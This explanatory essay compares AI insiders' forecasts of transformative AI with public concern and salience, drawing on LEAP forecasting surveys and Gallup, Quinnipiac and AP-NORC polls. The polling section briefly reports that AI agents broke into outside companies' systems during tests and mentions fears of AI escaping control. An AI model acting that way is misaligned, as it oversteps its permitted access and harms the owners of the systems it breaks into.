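# Why public attention lags insider expectations about transformative AI

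## Attention, concern and expectation: what is being compared

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who build or study AI expect it to change society sooner and more deeply than most other people do. In polls, members of the public say they worry about AI when asked about it, but few name it as a leading national problem. Researchers have spent more than fifty years studying why some problems get public attention and others don't, mostly using cases such as inflation, wars, pollution and crime, where people could already see the harm. AI fits this research less well because much of the argument about it concerns the future.

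The comparison is also easy to get wrong because a forecast, a worry and a political priority are different. A person can feel strongly about one and have almost no view on the others.

### What counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted a way to decide which AI developments deserved funding. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the one that farming or industrialisation brought. Karnofsky admitted that this leaves a lot to judgment, so the post adds a second definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. The first is that AI could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that drives a transition of that size. The second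 is that it could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of a human worker. The third is that a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives the transition itself.

All of these tests concern effects on the world, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are defined by capability. AGI usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain. A system that only read papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments would be neither, but it could be transformative if it sped up science enough.

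Other writers define transformative AI differently. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four published definitions and found all of them ambiguous. One refers to "radical changes" in welfare, wealth or power without indicating how radical. They proposed separate levels: practically irreversible change in one important area of life, as nuclear weapons brought to war; broad change across many sectors, as electricity brought; and change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

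Economists tend to define transformative AI by a numerical threshold. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, used AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, collected other people's thresholds, including AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs, and output growth of at least 30 percent a year, about ten times the industrial-era average. They also noted a flaw in counting tasks, since machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what workers did in 1800, and people moved on to other work. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), the same three economists set the threshold at productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical average, as the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025)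 reports. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, see "transformative effects" in the most extreme of their three scenarios, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

This range of meanings makes any survey hard to interpret, because a respondent who agrees that AI will transform society may be thinking of better customer service. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, complained that most people who come across Karnofsky's definition misunderstand it, though he called the misunderstanding natural. Consultancies and governments were already writing in 2018 that AI was transforming finance or American life, and they meant something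 far smaller. The insiders who use the word most seriously mean a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which says that AI could drive an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time.

### Insiders and the public

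Insiders are people with close knowledge of AI development, and they fall into two groups. AI company leaders and staff see unreleased models and internal plans, and their money and reputations depend on those models. The wider body of AI experts, such as professors, independent researchers and policy specialists, knows the field well and mostly has less to gain from promoting AI. The two groups also differ in what they predict. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes company leaders as speaking of AI that matches human intelligence in years, not decades.

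The two groups overlap. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the July statement, and one of its organisers, Anton Korinek, is a University of Virginia professor on leave at Anthropic. Expert panels mix the groups too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry as well as universities. Self-selection is another problem. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that people who answer surveys about advanced AI may be unusually enthusiastic about it, which would pull the results toward early dates.

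"The public" means a country's adults, as sampled in national surveys. In practice, it usually means American adults, because the longest-running evidence on national priorities is American. Some of them follow AI closely, forming what political scientists call an issue public, and a national average can hide them completely. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, belong to neither the public nor the insiders, so their forecasts are a useful check on both.

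### Expectation, concern and salience

An expectation is what a person thinks AI will do, and by when. "AI will replace accountants" has no date, so almost everyone could agree with it and mean different things. An expectation often includes a probability too. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years (by 2036) at 10 percent or more, and somebody could accept that figure while thinking it would more likely not happen. To measure expectations, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do each of eight cognitive tasks of increasing difficulty. They also asked how widely people would use it, how much it would raise productivity, whether it would replace workers or assist them, and how long a displaced worker would need to find another job. None of those questions requires a respondent to say whether the prospect is good or bad.

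Concern is how worried a person says they are when a survey asks about AI. Salience is how high a person ranks an issue among all issues, and pollsters usually measure it without prompting.

Consider an invented respondent, Dana, a hospital billing clerk. A pollster asks how worried she is about AI, and she says "very", because last month a caller with a cloned voice tried to get money out of her father. The pollster then asks when AI will be able to do most office work. Dana thinks of the hospital's software, which often crashes, and says not in the next thirty years. Asked for the country's most important problem, she says the cost of living. Her answers are consistent, though they put her at the top of the scale on concern, near the bottom on expectation, and at zero on salience. An engineer at an AI company could instead expect most office work to be automated by 2030, not be particularly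 worried about it, and name housing as the country's biggest problem.

### How the most-important-problem question works

The standard measure of salience in the United States is Gallup's question *What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?*, first asked in September 1935 (Gallup, 2025). The interviewer offers no list, so people answer in their own words, and they may name more than one problem. Coders then sort the answers into categories. CBS News, which has asked the same question in its own polls, has noted that some answers are idiosyncratic enough to be hard to categorise. The sorting could change the figure for AI a good deal, because a coder might put "Computers are taking all the jobs" under AI, technology or unemployment.

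Respondents' answers also vary widely. In *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, a report from Washington University in St. Louis, even the most frequent term came from only a small share of respondents. A low figure for any one issue is therefore weaker evidence of public indifference than it seems.

A closed question supplies the answers in advance. If the pollster reads out a list with AI on it, Dana will remember the voice on the phone. Unless she has to rank the items, she can call every one very important. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, found that scales running from "very important" to "not important at all" give almost no basis for telling issues apart. The open question has the opposite weakness. It mostly picks up whatever is at the top of a person's mind, so in principle an issue could be everybody's second-biggest problem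 and score close to zero.

Wlezien's main objection is that researchers treat answers to a question about problems as if they measured importance. In his account, a person's most important problem is the issue with the largest product of two things: how much it matters to them, and how much of a problem it is, meaning the gap between what they want and what they are getting.

Suppose Dana cares about only three issues, and weights them 0.4 for living costs, 0.3 for health care and 0.3 for AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, she scores how bad each problem is at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Multiplying each weight by its score gives 0.36, 0.24 and 0.15, so she names living costs as her top issue. If prices settle and the living costs score drops to 0.2, its product falls to 0.08 and she names health care. If hospitals then improve and the health care score drops to 0.4, its product falls to 0.12 and she names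 AI, which is still at 0.15, although neither AI nor her opinion of it has changed.

Wlezien tested the idea on Gallup's data for 1973 to 2000, using an index of leading economic indicators and the net share of Americans who disliked Russia as rough measures of how bad the economic and security problems were. Together they accounted for about 73 percent of the yearly variation in mentions of the economy, just under 60 percent for foreign affairs and about 68 percent for everything else. The measures are crude and there are only 28 annual readings, but they suggest that AI's share of mentions, which falls under "everything else", could rise or fall mainly because the economy had improved or worsened. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, gives the example of an economic crisis or a pandemic that takes immigration off voters' minds for a while, even though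 nothing about immigration has been settled.

*Distinguishing between most important problems and issues* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that people give strikingly similar answers when asked about the most important "issue" and the most important "problem", so rewording the question doesn't help much. Respondents also interpret the question differently. *Measuring issue salience in British elections* (Johns, 2010) separated a personal reading (what matters most to me) from a contextual one (what tops the national agenda). In the 2005 British campaign, many people cited prominent issues they knew little about, which fits the contextual reading.

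The word "today" in the survey question also matters for AI. Someone who expects AI to upend the job market in 2032 can honestly name a different problem in 2026. In Wlezien's terms, a future harm can carry a heavy weight and still have a low problem score. A low ranking for AI is therefore weak evidence that people disbelieve the forecasts.

### Three agendas

In political science, an agenda is the set of issues that a group is paying serious attention to at a given time. Researchers measure the news media's agenda by the number and prominence of stories, the public's usually by the "most important problem" survey question, and the government's by hearings, bills and budgets.

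Space is limited on all of these agendas, but issues reach each one by a different route. Editors want something new. Citizens respond to their bills, their jobs and what they have been hearing about. Officials respond to deadlines, court rulings and organised groups that know which committee to call. Some of those groups prefer to avoid publicity because it attracts opponents. A tax rule for industrial equipment can occupy legislators for months while almost no voters name it as a national problem, and a celebrity trial can lead the news for weeks without leading to a bill. Similarly, AI could be the subject of many hearings and headlines while hardly anyone names it when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem.

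The three agendas influence one another. The best-known influence is agenda-setting, in which heavy news coverage of an issue makes it seem more important to the public. Journalists, citizens and officials each draw on insiders' forecasts as far as they find them useful.

### Gaps and lags

A gap is the difference between two groups on one measure at one date, while a lag is the time one group takes to reach where the other was. In a hypothetical example, 60 percent of insiders and 25 percent of the public in 2026 expect AI to do most office work by 2035. The gap is 35 points. If the public's figure rises to 60 percent in 2030, the lag is four years. Surveys in 2026 could measure the gap but not show whether there is a lag, because the insiders' figure might instead fall to 25 percent, in which case the public was never behind. Insiders' forecasts and the public's priorities can't be compared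 to measure a gap because they have no common scale.

The claim that the public lags is therefore a prediction, so it must be testable. A workable version would be that, by a stated year, the public will have moved most of the way to the view insiders held at the start on the same question, and will stay there. Without a stated year, a defender can always say that the public hasn't caught up yet. The change has to last because news coverage can raise the public's figures for a few months whether or not the insiders' forecasts are any good. If the insiders are wrong, the changes they expect won't happen, and the public will have no lasting reason to adopt their view.

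Salience, the narrower sense of attention, is harder to predict even if the insiders turn out to be right. Wlezien points out that people seldom call something a problem when conditions are better than they had hoped. If AI cured diseases and raised wages, it could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and most people could still name something else when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem.

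## What the public, experts and AI companies forecast

Measuring a gap in expectations requires asking insiders and the public the same question with the same deadline, which most pollsters don't do. Pew Research Center, for example, has asked Americans how they think AI will affect the country over twenty years, but not for a number that could later be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked for such numbers about once a month since the summer of 2025, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

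### Who is on the panel, and how it works

Murphy and colleagues, who run LEAP, wanted experts a policymaker would be likely to consult, so they invited highly cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, staff of well-funded AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on policy. Only 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel mostly represents the wider body of AI experts. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

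Karnofsky's worry that enthusiasts are more likely to answer such surveys also applies here. Twenty-eight percent of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Staff of the top AI companies were under-represented, making up 8 percent of respondents and 18 percent of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list, and the main results barely changed, but reweighting can only correct for traits that the researchers recorded.

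For its public sample, the institute invited about 2,600 people from CloudResearch Connect, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, and chose those who had already worked hard on its earlier projects, some lasting several weeks. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education stopped at high school, and weighted the answers to match the American population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. The weighted sample could still consist of people who enjoy forecasting. If they follow AI more closely than other Americans do, LEAP understates the gap. Murphy and colleagues found some evidence against this, since members of the public with a good forecasting record expected neither more nor less progress than those with a poor one.

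Each survey has five or six questions, with background figures and rules for deciding the answer. For a quantity, such as AI's share of electricity use, panellists usually give a middle estimate, a low estimate that they think has a 25 percent chance of being too high, and a high estimate that they think has a 25 percent chance of being too low. The median member of the public spends 29 minutes on a survey, the median expert 44 and the median superforecaster 90.

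Panellists also compete for accuracy prizes under a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe. The simplest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an expert thinks an event is 60 percent likely, reporting 60 percent gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. Exaggerating to 90 percent gives 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9², or 0.33. The incentive to report honestly is presumably weaker for questions about 2040, because nobody will know the answer for years.

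### How far apart the forecasts are

In the 2025 surveys, the public usually expected less from AI than experts did. The first four rows below give each group's median forecast, and the last two give its average probability.

| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours that generative AI assists in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 | 20% | 12% |
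| Best AI score by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 75% | 50% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that by 2040 AI matters at least as much as electricity or cars | 63% | 43% |
| Chance that by 2040 AI matters at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution | 32% | 22% |

The last row comes closest to a forecast of transformative AI. Experts give that outcome only about a one-in-three chance by 2040, and the public thinks it even less likely.

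Murphy and colleagues counted 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. The public expected less progress than experts in 71 percent of them and more in 21 percent, and in the rest the difference was too small to tell from chance. The groups roughly agreed on electricity use. Experts expected AI to use 7 percent of American electricity in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports similar figures from the public.

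Expert and public forecasts overlap a great deal, and experts disagree with one another more than the typical expert disagrees with the typical member of the public. On work hours, the middle half of experts gave answers between 9 and 30 percent, a range that includes the public's median of 10. A randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58 percent of the time (ignoring ties), compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ.

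The public also gives lower odds of disaster. In the ninth survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked about the chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put it at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent and the median member of the public at 35 percent. But in the previous survey the public was also the least optimistic group, with only 42 percent expecting AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and almost 70 percent of superforecasters. Compared with superforecasters, the public expects AI to do less good and is less inclined to expect a catastrophe, which makes sense if it expects AI to matter less.

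### The disputed scenario question

In one early result, however, the public gave rapid AI progress a slightly higher chance than experts did. LEAP described three possible worlds at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in weeks and independently develops cancer cures. In the first report, published in November 2025, the average expert gave the rapid world a 23 percent chance and the public gave it 26 percent.

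Critics noticed that LEAP had asked what percentage of its panellists would, in 2030, pick each world as the best match for reality, not how likely each world was. The answers are therefore forecasts of vote shares, and a forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning.

Suppose two experts forecast what percentage of their panel will call progress rapid. Ana is sure that progress will be slow, but she expects 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid because her colleagues read evidence differently. Ben thinks there is a 23 percent chance that the world will change so much that every panellist picks "rapid", and a 77 percent chance that nobody will. If each reports an average expectation, both answer 23 percent, although Ana's probability of rapid progress is close to zero and Ben's is 23 percent.

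The institute asked in this odd way because no official statistic could settle whether progress was "rapid", and a later vote of the panel gives the organisers something to score forecasts against. Defenders also argue that, averaged over enough forecasters, the predicted vote is a fair stand-in for the probability that reality best matches a scenario. After a blogger known as titotal explained the error, the institute changed the wording. In the revised text, the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose "rapid". According to a comment under its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected that post too.

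Another objection was that panellists who expected less progress than the slow world describes had no lower option, since that world includes household robots that make coffee and unload dishwashers in some homes. The researchers replied that they had asked for the best match, which would be "slow" for anyone expecting less. They added that a few panellists thought the slow world had already arrived, so people disagree about what AI can do now as well as what it will do later.

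The correction removes the main exception to the gap between experts and the public. The public's 26 percent is a guess about how a panel of experts will vote, so it is not evidence of whether ordinary people expect faster progress than experts do.

### Nine months later

LEAP is a panel, so the institute can ask the same people a question again and see whether their answers have changed. In the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will matter by 2040. Panellists spread their probability over levels of the "technological Richter scale", a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture and the Industrial Revolution at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. A person's expected level is the average of the levels weighted by their probabilities, so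 someone split evenly between 7 and 8 has an expected level of 7.5.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's account of that survey, reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

The gap between experts and the public widened from 0.68 in 2025 to 0.81 in 2026, even though the public's figure rose by 0.07 over those nine months. At that pace, the public would take almost nine years to reach the experts' 2026 figure. Superforecasters, who are 0.17 short of it, would take about four months at their own pace.

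This arithmetic only illustrates what a lag would look like. Two readings can't show whether change is steady, and the public's movement is so small that a slight measurement error greatly changes the answer. If the true change had been 0.04, the public would need fifteen years, and if it had been 0.10, six. Experts' views will also change, and if both groups kept to their 2026 pace, the public would never catch up. Opinion may also jump when something happens that people can see for themselves, which a straight-line projection doesn't account for.

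The rise in experts' forecasts was modest. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74 percent stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15 percent raised it by more than a point and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point. The clearest change was in the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who picked level 8, electricity's level, grew from 38 to 53 percent. Experts gave level 9 or 10 an average probability of 35 percent, so a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution remained a minority expectation among them in 2026.

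METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest software tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In the same survey, the institute asked when an AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

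The groups made similar forecasts for the near term. When the survey opened, the record at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year.

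The public thus forecast that the record would double in eight months but then take ten years or more to go from 3 hours to 8, or about one doubling every seven or eight years. Experts expected a milder slowdown, with medians that imply a doubling about every three years after 2026. Some slowing is plausible, but the earlier trend pointed the other way. In 2025 one panellist interpreted METR's results as a four- to tenfold increase every year, and Murphy and colleagues thought the true rate was probably in that range. If that rate also applied to the 80 percent measure, progress from 3.1 hours in May 2026 would reach eight hours between October 2026 and January 2027.

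Drug forecasts follow the same pattern, with the public's forecasts falling below experts' mainly for more distant years. The public expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 2.5 percent of new-drug sales in 2027, while experts expected 1.6 percent. For 2040, the public expected a much smaller share than experts did.

### Experts lag behind events too

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and only one had been solved at the time. The median expert put the chance at 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. On this question, the public's forecasts were much the same as the experts'.

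About a year later, in September 2026, Scientific American reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the proof after learning about his work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, which OpenAI denied. That dispute is about credit and doesn't affect whether AI solved the problem. The model's proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid. Scientific American noted that it answers the Clay problem "as written", although some mathematicians might call that a loophole. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a proof that doesn't use an outside force. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that in the same month Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the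 seven Clay problems, and published a computer-checkable proof of 17 million lines.

A single event can't show that a 60 percent forecast was wrong. The experts did misjudge the timing, but the question's rules also lowered their near-term forecasts. LEAP counts a problem as solved only once the Clay Institute has accepted the solution, which can't happen until at least two years after publication. A proof from September 2026 therefore can't count before September 2028, and forecasters who gave a low chance for 2027 will score well even though the proof came early. In the interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, says he put 2027 at 2 percent for this reason. He put 2030 at 40 percent, twice the median, largely because Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said in January 2025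 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do it within a year and a half. A different company did it about two months after that period ended. Many of the forecasters who gave lower figures had dismissed Hassabis's statement or not mentioned it.

The 2040 figure left a 40 percent chance that fifteen years would not be enough, and the rules hardly affect it. Doubters argued, reasonably, that a gifted teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while Millennium problems can take whole careers and need new concepts. The president of the Clay Institute had in effect made the same argument in June 2025 by saying that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

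Experts have underestimated AI progress elsewhere too. In late 2025 LEAP's median expert expected the best AI to score 14 percent in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030, on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. The institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that the set held only 15 problems, so the score meant five right answers, and that earlier models had together solved three of them. That makes the jump look smaller, but GPT-5.2 still matched the 2030 forecast within weeks of the survey closing.

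General forecasting skill didn't help much. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall, and both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

However, AI has moved fastest in benchmarks and mathematics, where results are also easiest to check. Most of LEAP's forecasts about work hours, driverless cars and new drugs, which would affect more people's lives, are for dates that have not yet arrived. Experts could be underestimating progress in benchmarks and mathematics while overestimating how quickly these other changes will happen.

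Pollsters can also lag behind events. On 21 November 2026, the day after Alpöge posted the Riemann proof, the polling firm YouGov asked, in *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026), whether AI would be able to solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. The question was in the future tense, although in the previous three months AI had solved two problems that had defeated mathematicians for well over a century.

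### What company leaders predict

The leaders of AI companies expect far more from AI, and much sooner, than the experts on the panel do. Murphy and colleagues collected the leaders' public statements from 2024 and 2025. Elon Musk of xAI thought it increasingly likely that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and perhaps smarter than all humans combined by 2027 or 2028. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Hassabis was the most cautious, with a timeline of five to ten years from August 2025, though he said AI might be ten times bigger and ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution.

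In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and said that if this happened, it would most likely be around 2050. Together, these answers imply a roughly 40 percent chance by 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent and a median year of 2047. Company leaders expect AGI about twenty years earlier, partly because they define it more loosely. LEAP's AGI must be on sale, cost no more than five times what a human worker does, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks. But definitions alone can't explain a gap that large, which is also much larger than the seven-year gap between experts and the public on eight-hour software tasks.

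Economic forecasts differ just as widely. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in America to grow by 2 percent between 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with the 6.8 percent implied by the recent trend. Amodei had also described 20 percent annual growth in developing countries as a dream scenario. In the tenth survey, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected that even if AI advanced rapidly, those countries would grow by about 6 percent in 2050 and advanced economies by 5 percent. Growth of 5 percent would be more than double the recent rate in advanced economies, but far below the 30 percent that some economists require before they call AI transformative.

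Profession made almost no difference to forecasts in LEAP, so the companies' financial interest and economists' sceptical training probably don't explain all of this gap. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in 408 ways and found significant differences in 32, or 7.8 percent; chance alone would produce about 5 percent. The subgroups are small, so the comparisons could have missed real differences. Chief executives stand out, but ordinary industry employees on the panel forecast much as academics do. The institute and its academic partners do treat the professions as separate groups, and for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) they recruited 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy specialists, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

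AI company leaders' forecasts have a mixed record so far. The date Musk gave for AI overtaking any single human passed, and months later the median expert still placed AGI decades away. In 2025, one panellist called Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code within six months a "fantastic dud". But Hassabis's statement about mathematics was a better guide than the panel's median forecast.

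Company leaders also see evidence that others don't. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. This supports the mechanism behind the shortest forecasts, AI speeding up AI research, but only for tasks with clear goals, which AI handles best. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so neither the public nor most of the experts on LEAP's panel can check it.

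## Worried when asked, but not a priority: what the polls show

The public expects less from AI than experts do, yet most Americans say AI worries them. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 38 percent of adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests that summer, and Quinnipiac mentioned "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" when it released the results.

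Gallup's open question gets very different answers. Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a running table of monthly results, shows that 1 percent of Americans named the advancement of computers or technology in both August and September 2026. An answer about AI would most naturally go in that category.

Among 1,000 typical Americans, about 730 would say they were concerned about AI and human survival if a pollster asked, and about ten would bring up technology unprompted. The two organisations interviewed different people, so these results don't show whether the ten are among the 730.

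### A year of Gallup's figures

The earliest months in the table below come from Gallup (2026), which gives the detailed results of the May poll. Gallup prints an asterisk for any share under half a percent.

| Month | Computers and technology | All economic problems |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | under 0.5% | 30% |
| December 2025 | 1% | 35% |
| January 2026 | under 0.5% | 28% |
| February 2026 | under 0.5% | 25% |
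| March 2026 | under 0.5% | 32% |
| April 2026 | 1% | 32% |
| May 2026 | under 0.5% | 37% |
| June 2026 | under 0.5% | 36% |
| July 2026 | under 0.5% | 28% |
| August 2026 | 1% | 38% |
| September 2026 | 1% | 31% |

The technology numbers are too small to show a trend. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 adults a month, so 1 percent is ten people, and sampling error could move the figure by about 0.6 points either way. The apparent rise to 1 percent in August and September could be chance. If the true share had been steady at half a percent, each month would have had a roughly even chance of rounding up to 1, and two in a row would happen about one time in four.

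The series also offers a small test of Wlezien's idea that an issue can rise in the polls because other problems have eased. Mentions of economic problems fell from 36 percent in June to 28 percent in July, while immigration rose from 9 to 12 percent and technology stayed under half a percent. One month is weak evidence, but it suggests that few people considered AI the next most important problem.

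Some complaints about AI are probably recorded under unemployment. But even if every mention of unemployment or jobs is counted as a mention of AI, the total is only about 2 percent in September and at most about 3 percent in any month from March onward.

Plenty of serious issues score just as low. Americans presumably care about crime, but it got only 1 percent in September, as did national security, abortion and the environment. Guns got less than half a percent. A few complaints make up most of the answers, with 30 percent of people naming the government or poor leadership, 13 percent the cost of living, 11 percent the economy in general and 10 percent immigration.

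Even people who worry about their own livelihood mostly don't mention it. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported in mid-September that 27 percent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20 percent a year earlier. When asked that month's open question, 1 percent of adults named unemployment or jobs.

People who follow AI closely had expected the public to say little about it. Forecasters answering *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, predicted 1.15 percent for the end of 2025. Gallup's December figure was 1 percent.

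### What worries people, and what they want done

Democrats worry about AI more than Republicans do. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace about right and 8 percent thought it too slow. The Economist and YouGov found a party gap of almost the same size in a poll they ran from 18 to 21 September. Fifty-three percent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, as did 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

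Part of that gap may have little to do with AI. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found in late October that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. Democrats may be more willing to call things serious while a Republican is president.

Polls show worry growing on some questions but not others. YouGov reported a quick rise, and Gallup's figure for workers rose seven points in a year. Quinnipiac also asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed between March and September 2026. In September, 53 percent expected more harm and 34 percent more good.

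People also worry about different dangers. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Many of the 73 percent who worry about human survival are therefore more afraid of people misusing AI than of a system escaping control, the danger that the summer's incidents brought into the news.

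More people support rules for AI than hold any one of these fears. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91 percent said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Eighty-six percent would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed this. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought protecting workers and keeping AI under human control should be high priorities for the government. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both points and on promoting innovation, but they disagreed about how much weight to give environmental harm and competition with other countries.

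The public has much less confidence in the people who would have to protect it. Seventy-four percent told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3 percent had a lot. In AP-NORC's poll, 31 percent approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Twenty-three percent trusted the Democratic Party more on the issue, 21 percent the Republican Party, and 39 percent neither.

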